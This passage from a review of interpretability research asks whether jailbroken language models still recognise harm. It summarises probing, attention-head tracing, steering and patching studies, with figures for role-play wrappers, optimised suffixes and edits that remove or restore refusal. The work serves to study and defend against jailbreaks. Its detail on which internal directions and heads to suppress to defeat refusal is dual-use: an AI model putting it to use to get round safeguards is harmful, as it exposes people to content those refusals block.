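Chowdhury and colleagues designed their role-play study around the contrast between harmful and benign requests. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another standard test set, and wrote a matched benign version of each by hand. They gave both versions to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B, first plain and then inside each of four role-play wrappers, which all had a persona, a scenario and instructions about the response. Depending on the model and test set, the models refused 41–99% of the harmful requests when they were plain and 0–10% when they were wrapped, averaged over the four wrappers.

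A jailbreak can only remove a refusal that exists, so they kept the requests that a model refused in plain form. They split these by whether the wrapper removed the refusal. For each group they computed the score $\rho = \delta \cdot r / \|r\|^2$, where $\delta$ is the harmful-minus-benign contrast with the wrapper and $r$ is the same contrast without it. They call the score harmfulness retention when it is computed over all the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when it is computed over the template tokens at the start of the answer. Each score is relative to the plain contrast at the same position, so a retention of 0.8 and a transfer of 0.1 are fractions of two different contrasts. The table gives the results for AdvBench, averaged over the wrappers and the last quarter of the layers.

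| Model | Retention, refusal removed | Retention, still refused | Transfer, refusal removed | Transfer, still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Qwen3 has no figures for refused requests because every wrapper removed every refusal. Both scores were somewhat higher on HarmBench, but the pattern was the same.

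If the lost-perception hypothesis is right and these jailbreaks work by blurring the difference between harmful and benign requests, retention should be lower where the jailbreaks succeeded. The two retention columns show that it was slightly lower in Llama, slightly higher in Gemma and about the same in Qwen2.5. Transfer was two to three times as high when the model still refused. Successful and failed role-plays therefore differ at the start of the answer and hardly at all in the request's own tokens.

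Retention measures only the contrast between the readings for harmful and benign requests, so these results don't contradict Ball and colleagues. A wrapper could lower both readings and still have a retention of 0.8.

Transfer is surprisingly low for the requests that the model still refused inside the wrapper. In these pairs, the model refused the harmful requests and answered most of the benign ones, both with and without the wrapper. If the answer start carried only the decision to refuse, transfer should be close to 1, but it was 0.26 to 0.30. A refusal in the middle of a role-play may have a different internal form from a plain one, perhaps because it opens with different words. Whatever the reason, most of the fall in transfer occurs whether or not the jailbreak works, and only the remaining difference is associated with the outcome.

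That difference comes from groups of uneven size. On AdvBench, two of the wrappers produced only four or five refusals from Llama, against more than 450 successes. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore computed a common plain contrast from separate requests and dropped wrappers with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 refusals. The gap in transfer between the groups was still 0.22 to 0.30 on AdvBench and 0.29 to 0.45 on HarmBench, and every 95% interval excluded zero.

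A low score can mean that the contrast has become shorter or that it has turned to point elsewhere. Chowdhury and colleagues separated the two by writing the score as the product of a length ratio and a cosine:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|r\|} \cdot \cos(\delta, r).$$

For Llama's successful jailbreaks on AdvBench, the contrast at the request kept 99% of its length and had a cosine of 0.81 with the plain contrast. At the answer start, it kept 29% of its length and had a cosine of 0.47. Shortening and turning the contrast both lower transfer, but shortening tracks the outcome more consistently. Twenty combinations of model, test set and wrapper had both successes and refusals. At the answer start, the contrast was shorter for successes than for refusals in all 20, and had turned further from the plain contrast in 13.

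The average contrast between harmful and benign prompts can shrink without the model losing a matching share of the information. If the scatter among individual prompts shrank by the same factor, a probe could separate the two as well as before.

The pattern also appeared outside the main experiment. On Llama 3.1 70B, tested with one wrapper, successful jailbreaks had a retention of 0.74 and a transfer of 0.07. Transfer was 0.17 when the model still refused. On three of the smaller models, automatically generated role-play prompts had retention of 0.88 to 0.94 and transfer of 0.05 to 0.09. These figures are averages over all layers, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

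### Putting the missing contrast back

To test whether the answer start matters causally, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing contrast to wrapped harmful prompts. At one layer, they changed the activation $h$ of every template token at the answer start to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r_{\text{start}} - \delta_{\text{start}}).$$

On AdvBench, the edit at its best settings brought refusal back to 100% in Llama under all four wrappers, to between 92 and 100% in Gemma, and to between 71 and 100% in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, for which only one strength was planned, the edit restored nearly all refusals under two wrappers and almost none under a third.

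The reverse edit removed the plain contrast's direction from plain harmful requests. At the best settings on AdvBench, this stopped 95 to 96% of refusals in Llama and 65 to 76% in Gemma. In Qwen3, it lowered the refusal rate by only about 6 percentage points on AdvBench but by 34 points on HarmBench, so Qwen3's refusals depend on this direction more for some requests than for others.

These edits show that states at the answer start can control refusal, but not that restoring the contrast to its normal strength would be enough. The best repairs used an $\alpha$ of 1.5 to 3, which adds considerably more than was missing. The best removals used 2 to 3, which reverses the direction instead of deleting it. Chowdhury and colleagues describe these tests as exploratory because they did not check the edits on separate requests.

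Chowdhury and colleagues edited only the answer start, where a push towards refusal should work under either hypothesis. Strengthening the contrast at the request, and leaving the answer start alone, would be a better test. If this didn't change the model's response, it would support the view that the model still recognises harm and that something later has failed.

The repair was applied only to harmful prompts, so its effect on benign requests is unknown. It could make models refuse many more of them, since a related edit did so in Llama and Gemma. That edit, which steered against the scenario's average effect at the start of the answer, hardly changed benign refusals in Qwen3.

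Patching was more selective than steering. In Llama, the patch to three attention heads that sharply reduced harmful answers raised refusals of benign requests by only 0.4 percentage points. This is probably because steering adds one average vector to every prompt, while patching restores what those heads computed for the same request without the scenario. The heads must therefore carry information that differs between harmful and benign requests and that the scenario disrupts. This information could be a judgement of harm or a decision to refuse already computed in earlier layers.

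The low rate of benign refusals doesn't mean the model was helpful. Before any patching, only 14% of its answers to these wrapped benign requests were useful, and 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

### Other explanations for the role-play pattern

For Llama and the Qwen models, the plain prompts included a one-line system message and the wrapped prompts did not, so part of the change between them may come from removing that message. Gemma is a partial control because its template does not accept system messages, so neither version had one. Its scores of 0.80 and 0.11 are close to those of the other models, which suggests that the pattern can appear without removing a system message. The missing message also can't easily explain why transfer differs between successful and failed jailbreaks, since the wrapped prompts lacked it in both groups.

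However, Gemma's groups are less reliable than they look. For three of the four models, Chowdhury and colleagues sorted replies by matching set phrases. This method classed 53% of Gemma's replies to plain AdvBench requests as refusals, while a language model that judged separately generated replies to about half of those requests classed 99% as refusals. Such errors would probably blur the difference between the groups more than create it, but they weaken the one control for the system message.

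Nobody independently checked that the benign counterparts were benign. Chowdhury and colleagues found that one still contained a harmful request and another was malformed. They removed both from the patching results, which changed very little, but did not recompute the retention and transfer scores. In the patching experiment, the judge also rated 31% of the unedited answers to wrapped benign requests as harmful. The wrapper may have led the model to produce harmful content that the request didn't ask for, the counterparts may have been less benign than intended, or the judge may have been wrong.

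High retention also has explanations that don't involve recognition of harm. The wrapper's instructions about the response come after the request, so they cannot affect activations at the request's tokens and cannot change retention. The two requests in each pair also differ in wording, and they still do inside the wrapper. Activations averaged over the request's tokens will reflect that difference even in a model with no concept of harm. Wrapping pairs of benign requests that differ by a similar number of words would show how much retention comes from wording alone. Without that comparison, a retention of 0.8 supports recognition less strongly than the link between transfer and refusal supports a change at the answer start.

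Chowdhury and colleagues propose a "safety relay" that carries the distinction between harmful and benign from the request to the decision to refuse, but they have not identified such a pathway. They searched Llama for later components that pass on the effect of their patches, but restoring the candidates' original outputs weakened the effect no more than restoring those of nearby controls. They also leave open whether the patches restore refusal through the contrast that transfer measures. The whole wrapper can affect the model's processing at the start of the answer, but only the part before the request can affect its processing at the request, so the two positions could differ this much even if no signal was lost between them.

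## What changes from layer to layer

The signals at the request and at the start of the answer build up over dozens of layers, and a jailbreak could interfere at any of them. If it makes the model perceive less harm, the harm signal should already be weak in the layers where it normally forms. If the model still perceives the harm, the signal should form as usual but fail to produce a refusal in later layers.

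The meaning of a reading also depends on the layer it comes from. The earliest layers mostly reflect a prompt's wording. In the last layers, the activation where the answer starts largely determines the reply's first word, so two prompts can produce different activations there simply because the model is about to answer one and refuse the other.

### Early separation, later refusal

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early layer-by-layer account of jailbreaks. In it, early layers separate harmful requests from harmless ones, middle layers connect the harmful ones with negative words, and late layers turn those words into a refusal. A jailbreak leaves the separation intact but disturbs the connection to negative words.

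Zhou and colleagues' evidence for the early stage comes from two simple classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network. They trained both at every layer to tell harmful questions from harmless ones, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. The harmful questions came from three public test sets, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Accuracy was close to chance before the first layer, because chat prompts all end in the same template token. It approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% a few layers later. The classifiers did about as well on base models, which have had no safety training. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn the distinction from their original training text, and that safety training connects it to refusal.

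The first layer can do little more than gather words from the request, so the classifiers may have reached such high accuracy after so few layers simply by detecting alarming vocabulary or the style of the AI-written questions. A base model's activations would contain that information too.

The result for jailbreaks is even harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues used optimised suffixes, evolved templates and a nested-fiction template, and trained the classifiers to sort prompts into harmless, plainly harmful and jailbroken. By layer 5, counting from 0, both classifiers were at least 97% accurate on all ten chat models. They inferred that jailbreaks are unlikely to mislead the model in its early layers. But the jailbreaks had their own category, so a classifier could identify them by their unusual format even if the activations didn't mark them as harmful. A better test is to train the classifier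 only on plain prompts and then apply it to jailbreaks. When He and colleagues did this, their probes classified most attacks as safe in about the first ten layers.

Zhou and colleagues translated each middle-layer activation into the words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, words with a positive or negative tone appeared around layers 16 to 24. The base model produced only neutral formatting words in those layers. Under jailbreaks, words of mixed tone or openings such as "Sure" replaced the negative words.

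They also measured how uniform these words were across harmful prompts. For each layer, they found the five words that most often appeared among the model's top five guesses, then averaged the share of prompts on which each one appeared. The result was 0.81 in Llama 2 13B, where 1% of jailbreaks succeeded, and 0.25 in Vicuna 7B, where 65% did. Across seven models, the correlation between uniformity and jailbreak success was −0.81. But a model that refuses nearly everything in the same words will have uniform middle layers whatever causes its refusals, so we can learn little about the mechanism from this correlation.

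In a causal test, researchers replaced the activation at the last token in layer 23 with one from a harmless prompt, just before the model produced its first word. With no jailbreak present, the share of harmful answers rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna 7B and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama 3 8B. In the two Llama 2 models, it rose from zero to less than 2%. The replacement discards everything the model had computed at that token, including any harm signal, so the test can't show that a jailbreak leaves recognition of harm intact and breaks only its link to refusal.

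The edit may also have worked mainly by changing the opening word, which doesn't reliably predict the rest of the response. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) ran patching experiments on Qwen2.5 3B with a harmful question and a closely matched harmless one. Some patches restored only the "I'm" that begins an apology, and the model completed it as "I'm happy".

### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

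Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, examined individual attention heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They reported that the attacks disrupt early layers most, while many heads in the middle layers stay active. This is nearly the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues reported.

They began with the refusal direction, which they computed as Arditi and colleagues had, in layer 12 of Llama 3 and layer 14 of Llama 2. They then worked backwards to find the heads that feed it. An attention head takes a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens. One matrix, $W_V$, reads the information and another, $W_O$, writes the result into the residual stream. Both operations are linear, so a direction in the head's output has an exact counterpart inside the head. If $r^{(l)}$ is the traced direction at layer $l$, the counterpart for head $h$ and the direction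 one layer further back are

$$r_v^{(l,h)} = \big(W_O^{(l,h)}\big)^{\top} r^{(l)}, \qquad r^{(l-1)} = \sum_h \big(W_V^{(l,h)}\big)^{\top} r_v^{(l,h)}.$$

A head's score on a prompt is the dot product of $r_v^{(l,h)}$ and the head's output at the end of the instruction. A high score means the head pushes the later activation towards refusal.

The tracing is approximate because it ignores the MLPs and the rescaling of activations between layers. The formula also has no term for the residual stream, which carries a head's output forward unchanged. A head in layer 0 can write directly to the refusal direction in layer 12, but the formula follows only routes that pass through a head in every layer in between. The scores are therefore least certain for the earliest heads, which are the ones the attacks seem to suppress.

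Yin and colleagues sorted the heads by comparing scores on harmless prompts, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on attacked versions of the same requests that it answered. The attacks included optimised suffixes, evolved templates, rewrites by an attacker model and long prompts filled with examples. Of about 10,000 attack samples, only 378 for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 met the requirement that the model refuse the plain request and answer the attacked one.

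Their measure of difference is the overlap between two distributions of scores, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx.$$

The overlap between two distributions of scores runs from 0 if they never overlap to 1 if they are identical. The researchers kept the heads whose scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. They counted a head as stable if its scores for requests with and without the attack overlapped by more than 0.5. They classed the remaining heads by whether the attack lowered or raised the average score.

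If two bell curves of equal width have an overlap of 0.5, their averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, so even a "stable" head may have weakened noticeably.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416, in layers 0–12 | 480, in layers 0–14 |
| Stable under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Suppressed by attack | 21 | 20 |
| Strengthened by attack | 17 | 19 |
| Harmful answers after intervening on eight suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
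| Harmful answers after intervening on all suppressed heads | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| Harmful answers after intervening on as many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3. The strengthened heads, which Yin and colleagues treat as robust, are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend heavily on the cut-off. In Llama 3, a cut-off of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed and 8 strengthened heads, while 0.6 gives 45 and 51. Yin and colleagues nevertheless report that their main conclusions hold across this range.

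The last three rows of the table come from plain harmful requests, which the models had almost always refused. At the end of the instruction, the researchers pushed the output of suppressed heads away from refusal, then counted harmful answers. Changing eight heads was enough to remove most refusals. The random control for Llama 3 used 21 heads and still had little effect.

An edit in the first few layers passes through all the later ones and has more opportunity to disrupt the model, so a stricter control would push the same heads in random directions. The intervention shows that suppressing these heads is enough to make the model comply. It doesn't show that real attacks succeed this way, and Yin and colleagues don't claim that it does. A more direct test would restore the heads to their normal activity during a successful attack and check whether refusal returned.

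### What stays active in the middle layers

Yin and colleagues suppressed the strengthened heads during successful attacks and measured activity as the average absolute score of the heads in the middle layers, up to layer 25. They did not measure how suppressing these heads affected the model's replies.

| Average absolute score in middle layers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.0086 | 0.397 |
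| Successful attack | 0.0062 | 0.222 |
| Successful attack, strengthened heads suppressed | 0.0053 | 0.181 |

The attacks alone removed 28% of the activity in Llama 3 and 44% in Llama 2. Suppressing the strengthened heads then removed 14% and 18% of what was left. So the middle layers stay active under attack, but less so than for a plain harmful request. Part of this remaining activity may oppose refusal, because attacks make some heads' scores strongly positive and others' strongly negative, and an absolute score counts heads that work against refusal as active too.

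Yin and colleagues then asked which tokens produce each head's score. Let $A_k$ be the attention the head pays to token $k$ from the end of the instruction, $v_k$ what it reads there, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation on harmless prompts. The token's contribution is

$$z_k = A_k \cdot \frac{v_k \cdot r_v - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The attention weights add up to 1, so the tokens' contributions add up to the head's standardised score. The researchers summed the contributions separately for the harmful request and the surrounding attack text. The median sum for the request was within ±0.15 for both suppressed and strengthened heads. For the attack text, it was about −1.5 for suppressed heads and +1.5 for strengthened ones.

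Yin and colleagues conclude that attack text suppresses certain heads without erasing the model's representation of harm. Their figures fit a less reassuring interpretation at least as well, because during an attack the harmful request itself contributes almost nothing to either type of head. The attack text activates the strengthened heads, which might be responding to something suspicious in it or only to its format. Testing harmless requests inside the same attack text would help separate these possibilities. The stable heads may be better evidence that the model still recognizes harm, since their activity changes less between plain and attacked requests.

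A more basic difficulty is that the traced direction is a refusal direction. Its persistence means that part of the refusal signal survives a successful attack, but this is evidence that the model still recognizes harm only if the direction also represents harm. It may, since Chua and colleagues found the harm and refusal directions most alike around layer 12 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. But if the two overlap that much there, a measurement at that depth can't show which of them survived.

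Yin and colleagues also built a detector from activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts, without training it on attacks. They compared it with the model's own refusals on ten test sets using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. On average, the detector scored 0.888 on Llama 3 8B, against 0.797 for refusals, and 0.752 on Llama 2 7B, against 0.664. But on Llama 2, refusals did slightly better on two of the three sets designed to test attacks. The activations contain more usable information about harm than the replies show, but on Llama 2 the detector's advantage comes largely from prompts other than jailbreaks.

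### Where interventions take effect

Yin and colleagues traced only attention heads up to the middle layers, so their method could have missed important components. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) suggests that it did. The study used a classifier to find the layers with the strongest signs of a jailbreak. Bypassing the whole output of those layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Bypassing only their attention stopped 61 jailbreaks. The study counted disrupted replies as successes, so some of the stopped jailbreaks may have produced garbled text.

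In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the most influential components were three heads in layer 15 for the role-play scenario and an MLP in layer 10 for the instructions about the response. These too lie outside the set of heads that Yin and colleagues searched. Three heads in layer 12 also mattered for the instructions. Replacing their outputs with those from a run without the instructions reduced harmful answers by 29.5 percentage points.

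On a smaller set of 32 requests, the rate of harmful answers fell by 40.6 percentage points when Chowdhury and colleagues replaced only the layer 10 MLP's output, by 34.4 when they replaced only the outputs of the layer 12 heads, and by 53.1 when they replaced both. Replacing the MLP's output had the same effect when they held the heads at their original values, so the MLP must affect the reply through something other than those heads.

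The same components were less effective at causing compliance than at preventing it. When the researchers inserted the layer 15 heads' outputs from a run with the scenario into a run without it, harmful answers rose by 20.5 points. The reverse swap had lowered them by 56 points. For the layer 12 heads, the rise was only 1.2 points. This difference would make sense if several components help to defeat refusal, so that repairing one can restore refusal but disturbing that one alone is seldom enough to defeat it.

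In these results, role-play takes effect in later layers than those where Yin and colleagues found most of the suppressed heads. The studies used different models, attacks and interventions, so both findings could be right. A gibberish suffix might disturb early processing of the text, while an ordinary role-play might not interfere until the model has begun to determine what kind of reply the prompt calls for.

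### Do harm and refusal separate with depth?

The harm signal can persist without the refusal signal only where the two are distinct. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a harm axis and a refusal axis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It was about −0.9 in the early layers and close to the level for random vectors in the late ones. They interpret this as an early reflex, in which harm and refusal are tightly linked, followed by a separation that jailbreaks exploit.

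Chua and colleagues obtained a different curve for the same Llama model, with a peak near layer 12 and a decline in late layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, they found low positive similarities (0.05 to 0.17) through most of the network and no comparable peak in the middle. The two studies' results agree reasonably well in the late layers but differ in the early ones, perhaps because the groups constructed their directions differently.

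Wu and colleagues ran prompts normally and again with the heads most important for refusal disabled. Let $c$ be the normal contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and $m$ the same contrast with those heads disabled. The harm axis comes from $m$, on the reasoning that whatever remains without the refusal heads is recognition. The refusal axis comes from what the heads add to the contrast, $c - m$. The researchers trained linear probes instead of subtracting averages, but by their own derivation the axes should approximate

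$$v_H \propto m, \qquad v_R \propto c - m, \qquad \cos(v_H, v_R) = \frac{m \cdot c - \|m\|^2}{\|m\|\,\|c - m\|}.$$

The contrast $m$ enters the two axes with opposite signs, which lowers their similarity. If $c$ and $m$ were equally long and unrelated, the similarity would be −0.71, not 0, so similarity between random vectors is the wrong baseline for judging the early result. The invented contrasts $m = (1, 0)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.2)$ give a value closer to the reported one. They point mostly the same way, yet $c - m = (-0.4, 0.2)$, and its similarity to $m$ is −0.89. This happens when disabling the heads makes the contrast stronger along the harm axis. The heads may oppose the harm signal in early layers, or disabling them may disturb the network in a way that has nothing to do with refusal.

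Chua and colleagues did not disable any attention heads, and they computed both directions from the same contrast, but at different tokens. Any harm information that attention carries from the request to the template therefore appears in both directions and makes them more similar. As a result, the two methods could produce curves with opposite signs from the same network.

A similarity near zero in the late layers is somewhat more informative in the study by Wu and colleagues. Their formula gives that result only if the contrast extends about as far along the harm axis with the refusal heads as without them. The heads would then leave the harm component unchanged and add something perpendicular to it, as their hypothesis predicts. But they trained the probes on only 40 examples of each kind, and noisy estimates of directions in thousands of dimensions tend to look perpendicular even when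 the true directions are not.

Wu and colleagues then steered the models along the harm axis on 100 prompts that had both an innocent and a sinister reading. The share of replies that took the sinister reading rose from 27 to 74% in Mistral and from 8 to 96% in Qwen, and reached 42% in Llama. About 93% of those replies were refusals in Mistral and Qwen, but fewer than 10% were in Llama, where most of the rest gave a sinister answer with a warning. Raising the harm signal led to refusal in two of the three models, even though the axes ended up close to perpendicular in all three.

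The axes indicate that a jailbreak could change one signal without the other in late layers. They do not show that any jailbreak does, because they come from plain requests rather than jailbreaks.

Wu and colleagues also translated the harm axis into words at three depths. At layers 5 and 15 it yielded mainly fragments of formatting and code, and it yielded explicitly harmful topics only in the last layer of Llama. They concluded that recognition of harm arises late, which seems to contradict the early separation that Zhou and colleagues reported. However, early activations need not translate directly into output words, so a classifier can detect a distinction long before it corresponds to anything the model would write.

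### A signal that peaks early and then drops

In a forum post, Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, followed prompts through all 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B using a measure of the author's own design. Each test uses a base prompt, a variant and a paraphrase of the base. At each layer, with $d$ standing for cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), the score is

$$S^{(l)} = d\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{base}},\, h^{(l)}_{\text{variant}}\big) - d\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{base}},\, h^{(l)}_{\text{paraphrase}}\big).$$

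The paraphrase is meant to remove differences due to wording alone. Hoffend wrote 300 such sets, 60 in each of five categories, and took the readings at a blank space inserted as the first token of the reply. In the four categories of plain harmful requests, the score rose from about 0.002 in the first layer to a peak around layer 75, then fell by only 6 to 13%, to about 0.35 in the last layer. In the jailbreak category, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

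Hoffend suggests, as one possible explanation, that the model detects the harm in a jailbreak and then overrides that detection in late layers. The unusual format of jailbreak prompts could also produce the pattern, and Hoffend did not test harmless requests in the same format.

The base prompt creates another problem. For plain harmful requests, the base is a harmless question on a related subject, so the score compares harmful with harmless. In the one jailbreak example that Hoffend prints, the base is the same harmful request without the jailbreak wrapper, so the score measures what the wrapper changes, not how much harm the model registers. If the model refuses both versions, their late activations should become more alike as it begins to produce similar replies, and a failed jailbreak would therefore lower the score. Hoffend does not report whether the jailbreaks worked.

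The rise for plain requests is also ambiguous. The model would normally answer the harmless base and refuse the harmful variant, so the late layers would differ because the replies differ. Most of the jailbreak signals also don't vanish. Hoffend classed 286 of the 300 variants as more distinct from their base in late layers than in early ones, and these must include at least 46 of the 60 jailbreaks.

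The table compares these results with the late-layer findings from earlier studies. The last column gives the hypothesis each result favours, allowing for the problems with each measure.

| Study | Model | Layers | Quantity measured | Hypothesis favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Ten chat models, 7B to 70B | 0–5 | Accuracy in sorting harmless, harmful and jailbroken prompts | Surviving recognition, weakly, because format could explain the accuracy |
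| Zhou and colleagues | Seven chat models | 16–24 in 32-layer models | Words decoded at the last token | A weaker refusal signal, which both hypotheses predict |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B | Suppressed heads mostly 0–3, strengthened heads mostly 5–12 | Heads' contributions to the refusal direction | Surviving recognition, if the direction also carries harm |
| He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Later layers | Probe for harm at the last token | Lost perception for three of seven attacks |
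| Chowdhury and colleagues | Three models, 7B to 9B | Last quarter | Contrast between harmful and benign requests | Surviving recognition under role-play |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 12–28 | Similarity to the harm direction | Depends on the attack: high for persona, near zero for code |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | All | Similarity between harm and refusal axes | Makes surviving recognition possible, but includes no jailbreaks |
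| Hoffend | Llama 3.1 70B | All 80 | Distance from a base prompt, less that of a paraphrase | Neither |

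## Whether a readable harm signal is one the model uses

Much of the evidence that jailbroken models still recognise harm comes from probes, or directions in the activations, that continue to separate harmful requests from harmless ones after a jailbreak. For this to show that the model recognises harm, the probe or direction must track harm itself, rather than a topic, an alarming word or a style of request, and the model must use the information being read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes cases where each condition fails. It adds that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise, even when the activations don't contain the property.

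Evidence that jailbreaks stop a model from perceiving harm is open to the same doubts. If a probe has learned to detect the style of plain harmful requests, a jailbreak that changes the style will lower the probe's reading even if the model represents the harm as strongly as before.

### What harm probes learn

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested harm probes on data unlike their training data. They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and read the last layer at the last token of each prompt. They trained each probe to distinguish a set of harmful prompts from the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new prompts from the same two sets, but between 0 and 43% on AdvBench and HarmBench, neither of which was used in training.

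Both of these test sets contain only harmful requests, so an accuracy of 0 means the probe classified every one as harmless. The probes that did worst were trained on a set called ForbiddenQuestions and scored at most 15% on the new sets. The form of the prompts may explain these low scores. A probe that had only learned to tell questions from instructions would do well on its training sets but classify AdvBench's commands as harmless.

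Wang and colleagues tested how much form matters by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o reword the innocent versions. The table gives the share of AdvBench prompts that the probes classified correctly. For the innocent versions, the correct label is "harmless".

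| Model | Harmful original | Innocent version, same form | Innocent version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the innocent requests until GPT-4o changed the requests' form. They also flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words. Probes on the first and middle layers failed on new data much as those on the last layer did. Two other types of classifier failed in the same way on the innocent requests.

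The researchers did not reword the harmful originals, which would have been a useful control. If the probes had still flagged the reworded versions, that would have shown they had learned something about harm as well as form. The researchers also found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, usually with over 95% accuracy. But that comparison used prompts from the training sets, where form and vocabulary are enough to identify the harmful requests, so it can't show that the probes had learned nothing more.

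When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models classified 96.5 to 100% of each set correctly, so the paper does not conclude that the models fail to understand harm. The models can use this information at least when a question calls for it, but the probes had failed to isolate it. Better training data can improve a probe. Mishra and colleagues' linear probe, for instance, kept its accuracy when persuasive framing disguised the request.

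The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, they lost much of that advantage and flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

Among the jailbreak studies, this objection applies most strongly to Zou and colleagues and to Chua and colleagues, who contrasted commands with chats. It applies less to Ball and colleagues and to Chowdhury and colleagues, who used matched pairs, although the two items in a pair may still differ in topic or by a single alarming word.

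### What it takes to show use

A probe that detects harm accurately may be reading a signal that refusal doesn't depend on. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* came from base models, which have had no training to refuse. They worked about as well on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each base model, even though the direction they read had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The signal a probe finds in a chat model may therefore predate the model's refusals, so finding it is weak evidence that refusals depend on it.

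Causal tests come closer to showing whether the model uses a harm signal, but they also leave gaps. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task showed that a harm direction can change the model's answer to a question about harm, but it did not show that refusal of a jailbroken request depends on that direction. Ball and colleagues' residual-vector test and Chowdhury and colleagues' repairs under role-play both linked changes in activations to the return of refusal. Neither showed that the model had complied because it perceived less harm.

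A signal that drives refusal on plain requests may also lose its influence inside a jailbreak, as the surviving-recognition hypothesis proposes. To support that hypothesis, researchers need to show that the part of the signal that normally drives refusal is still present when the model processes a jailbroken prompt. A stable probe reading isn't enough, because a probe adds up many features and the model may use only some of them.

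Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this problem with a probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and the probe has weights $w$, the probe's reading is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

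Suppose a harm probe gives one feature a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, and refusal depends only on the second. Both features have a strength of 1 for a plain harmful request, so the probe reads 4. A jailbreak that removes only the second feature lowers the reading to 3. The probe still classes the request as harmful, although the model has lost the only information about harm that affects refusal. Removing only the first feature instead lowers the reading to 1 but doesn't affect refusal.

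In the experiment, the researchers told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true or false. They ranked the features in two ways, by their alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 11 to 14% of the top features were the same in both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13 to 27% of the answers. Removing equally many features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

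When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the rest, the gap was smaller, with 12% for shared features and 8.5% for those that only the probe ranked highly. The probe's own features therefore have some effect. The study covers only truth, in one model, and a harm probe might align better with what its model uses, but nobody can tell whether it does from the probe's weights alone.

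A direct way to test whether a model uses its harm signal during a jailbreak is to remove the signal on jailbreak prompts that the model still refuses. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) did this with 200 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. It removed a harm direction at the layer where the harm reading rose most steeply, usually between layers 14 and 18, and reports that this disrupted the models' safety behaviour while their output stayed coherent. If the direction represents harm, the harm signal can still drive refusal during a jailbreak. But the direction may partly represent refusal, because the harm and refusal signals overlap in the middle layers and removing a refusal direction would have the same effect.

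### A used signal need not decide the outcome

A model can use a harm signal and still answer, if refusal also depends on other things. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, describe this possibility mathematically. They treat the input as a set of vectors that can change by tiny amounts. Let $g$ be the direction of change that raises refusal fastest. In the simplest case, the model's reading of harm responds to changes along only one direction, $\hat{u}$. What remains of $g$ after removing that direction is

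$$r = g - (g \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}.$$

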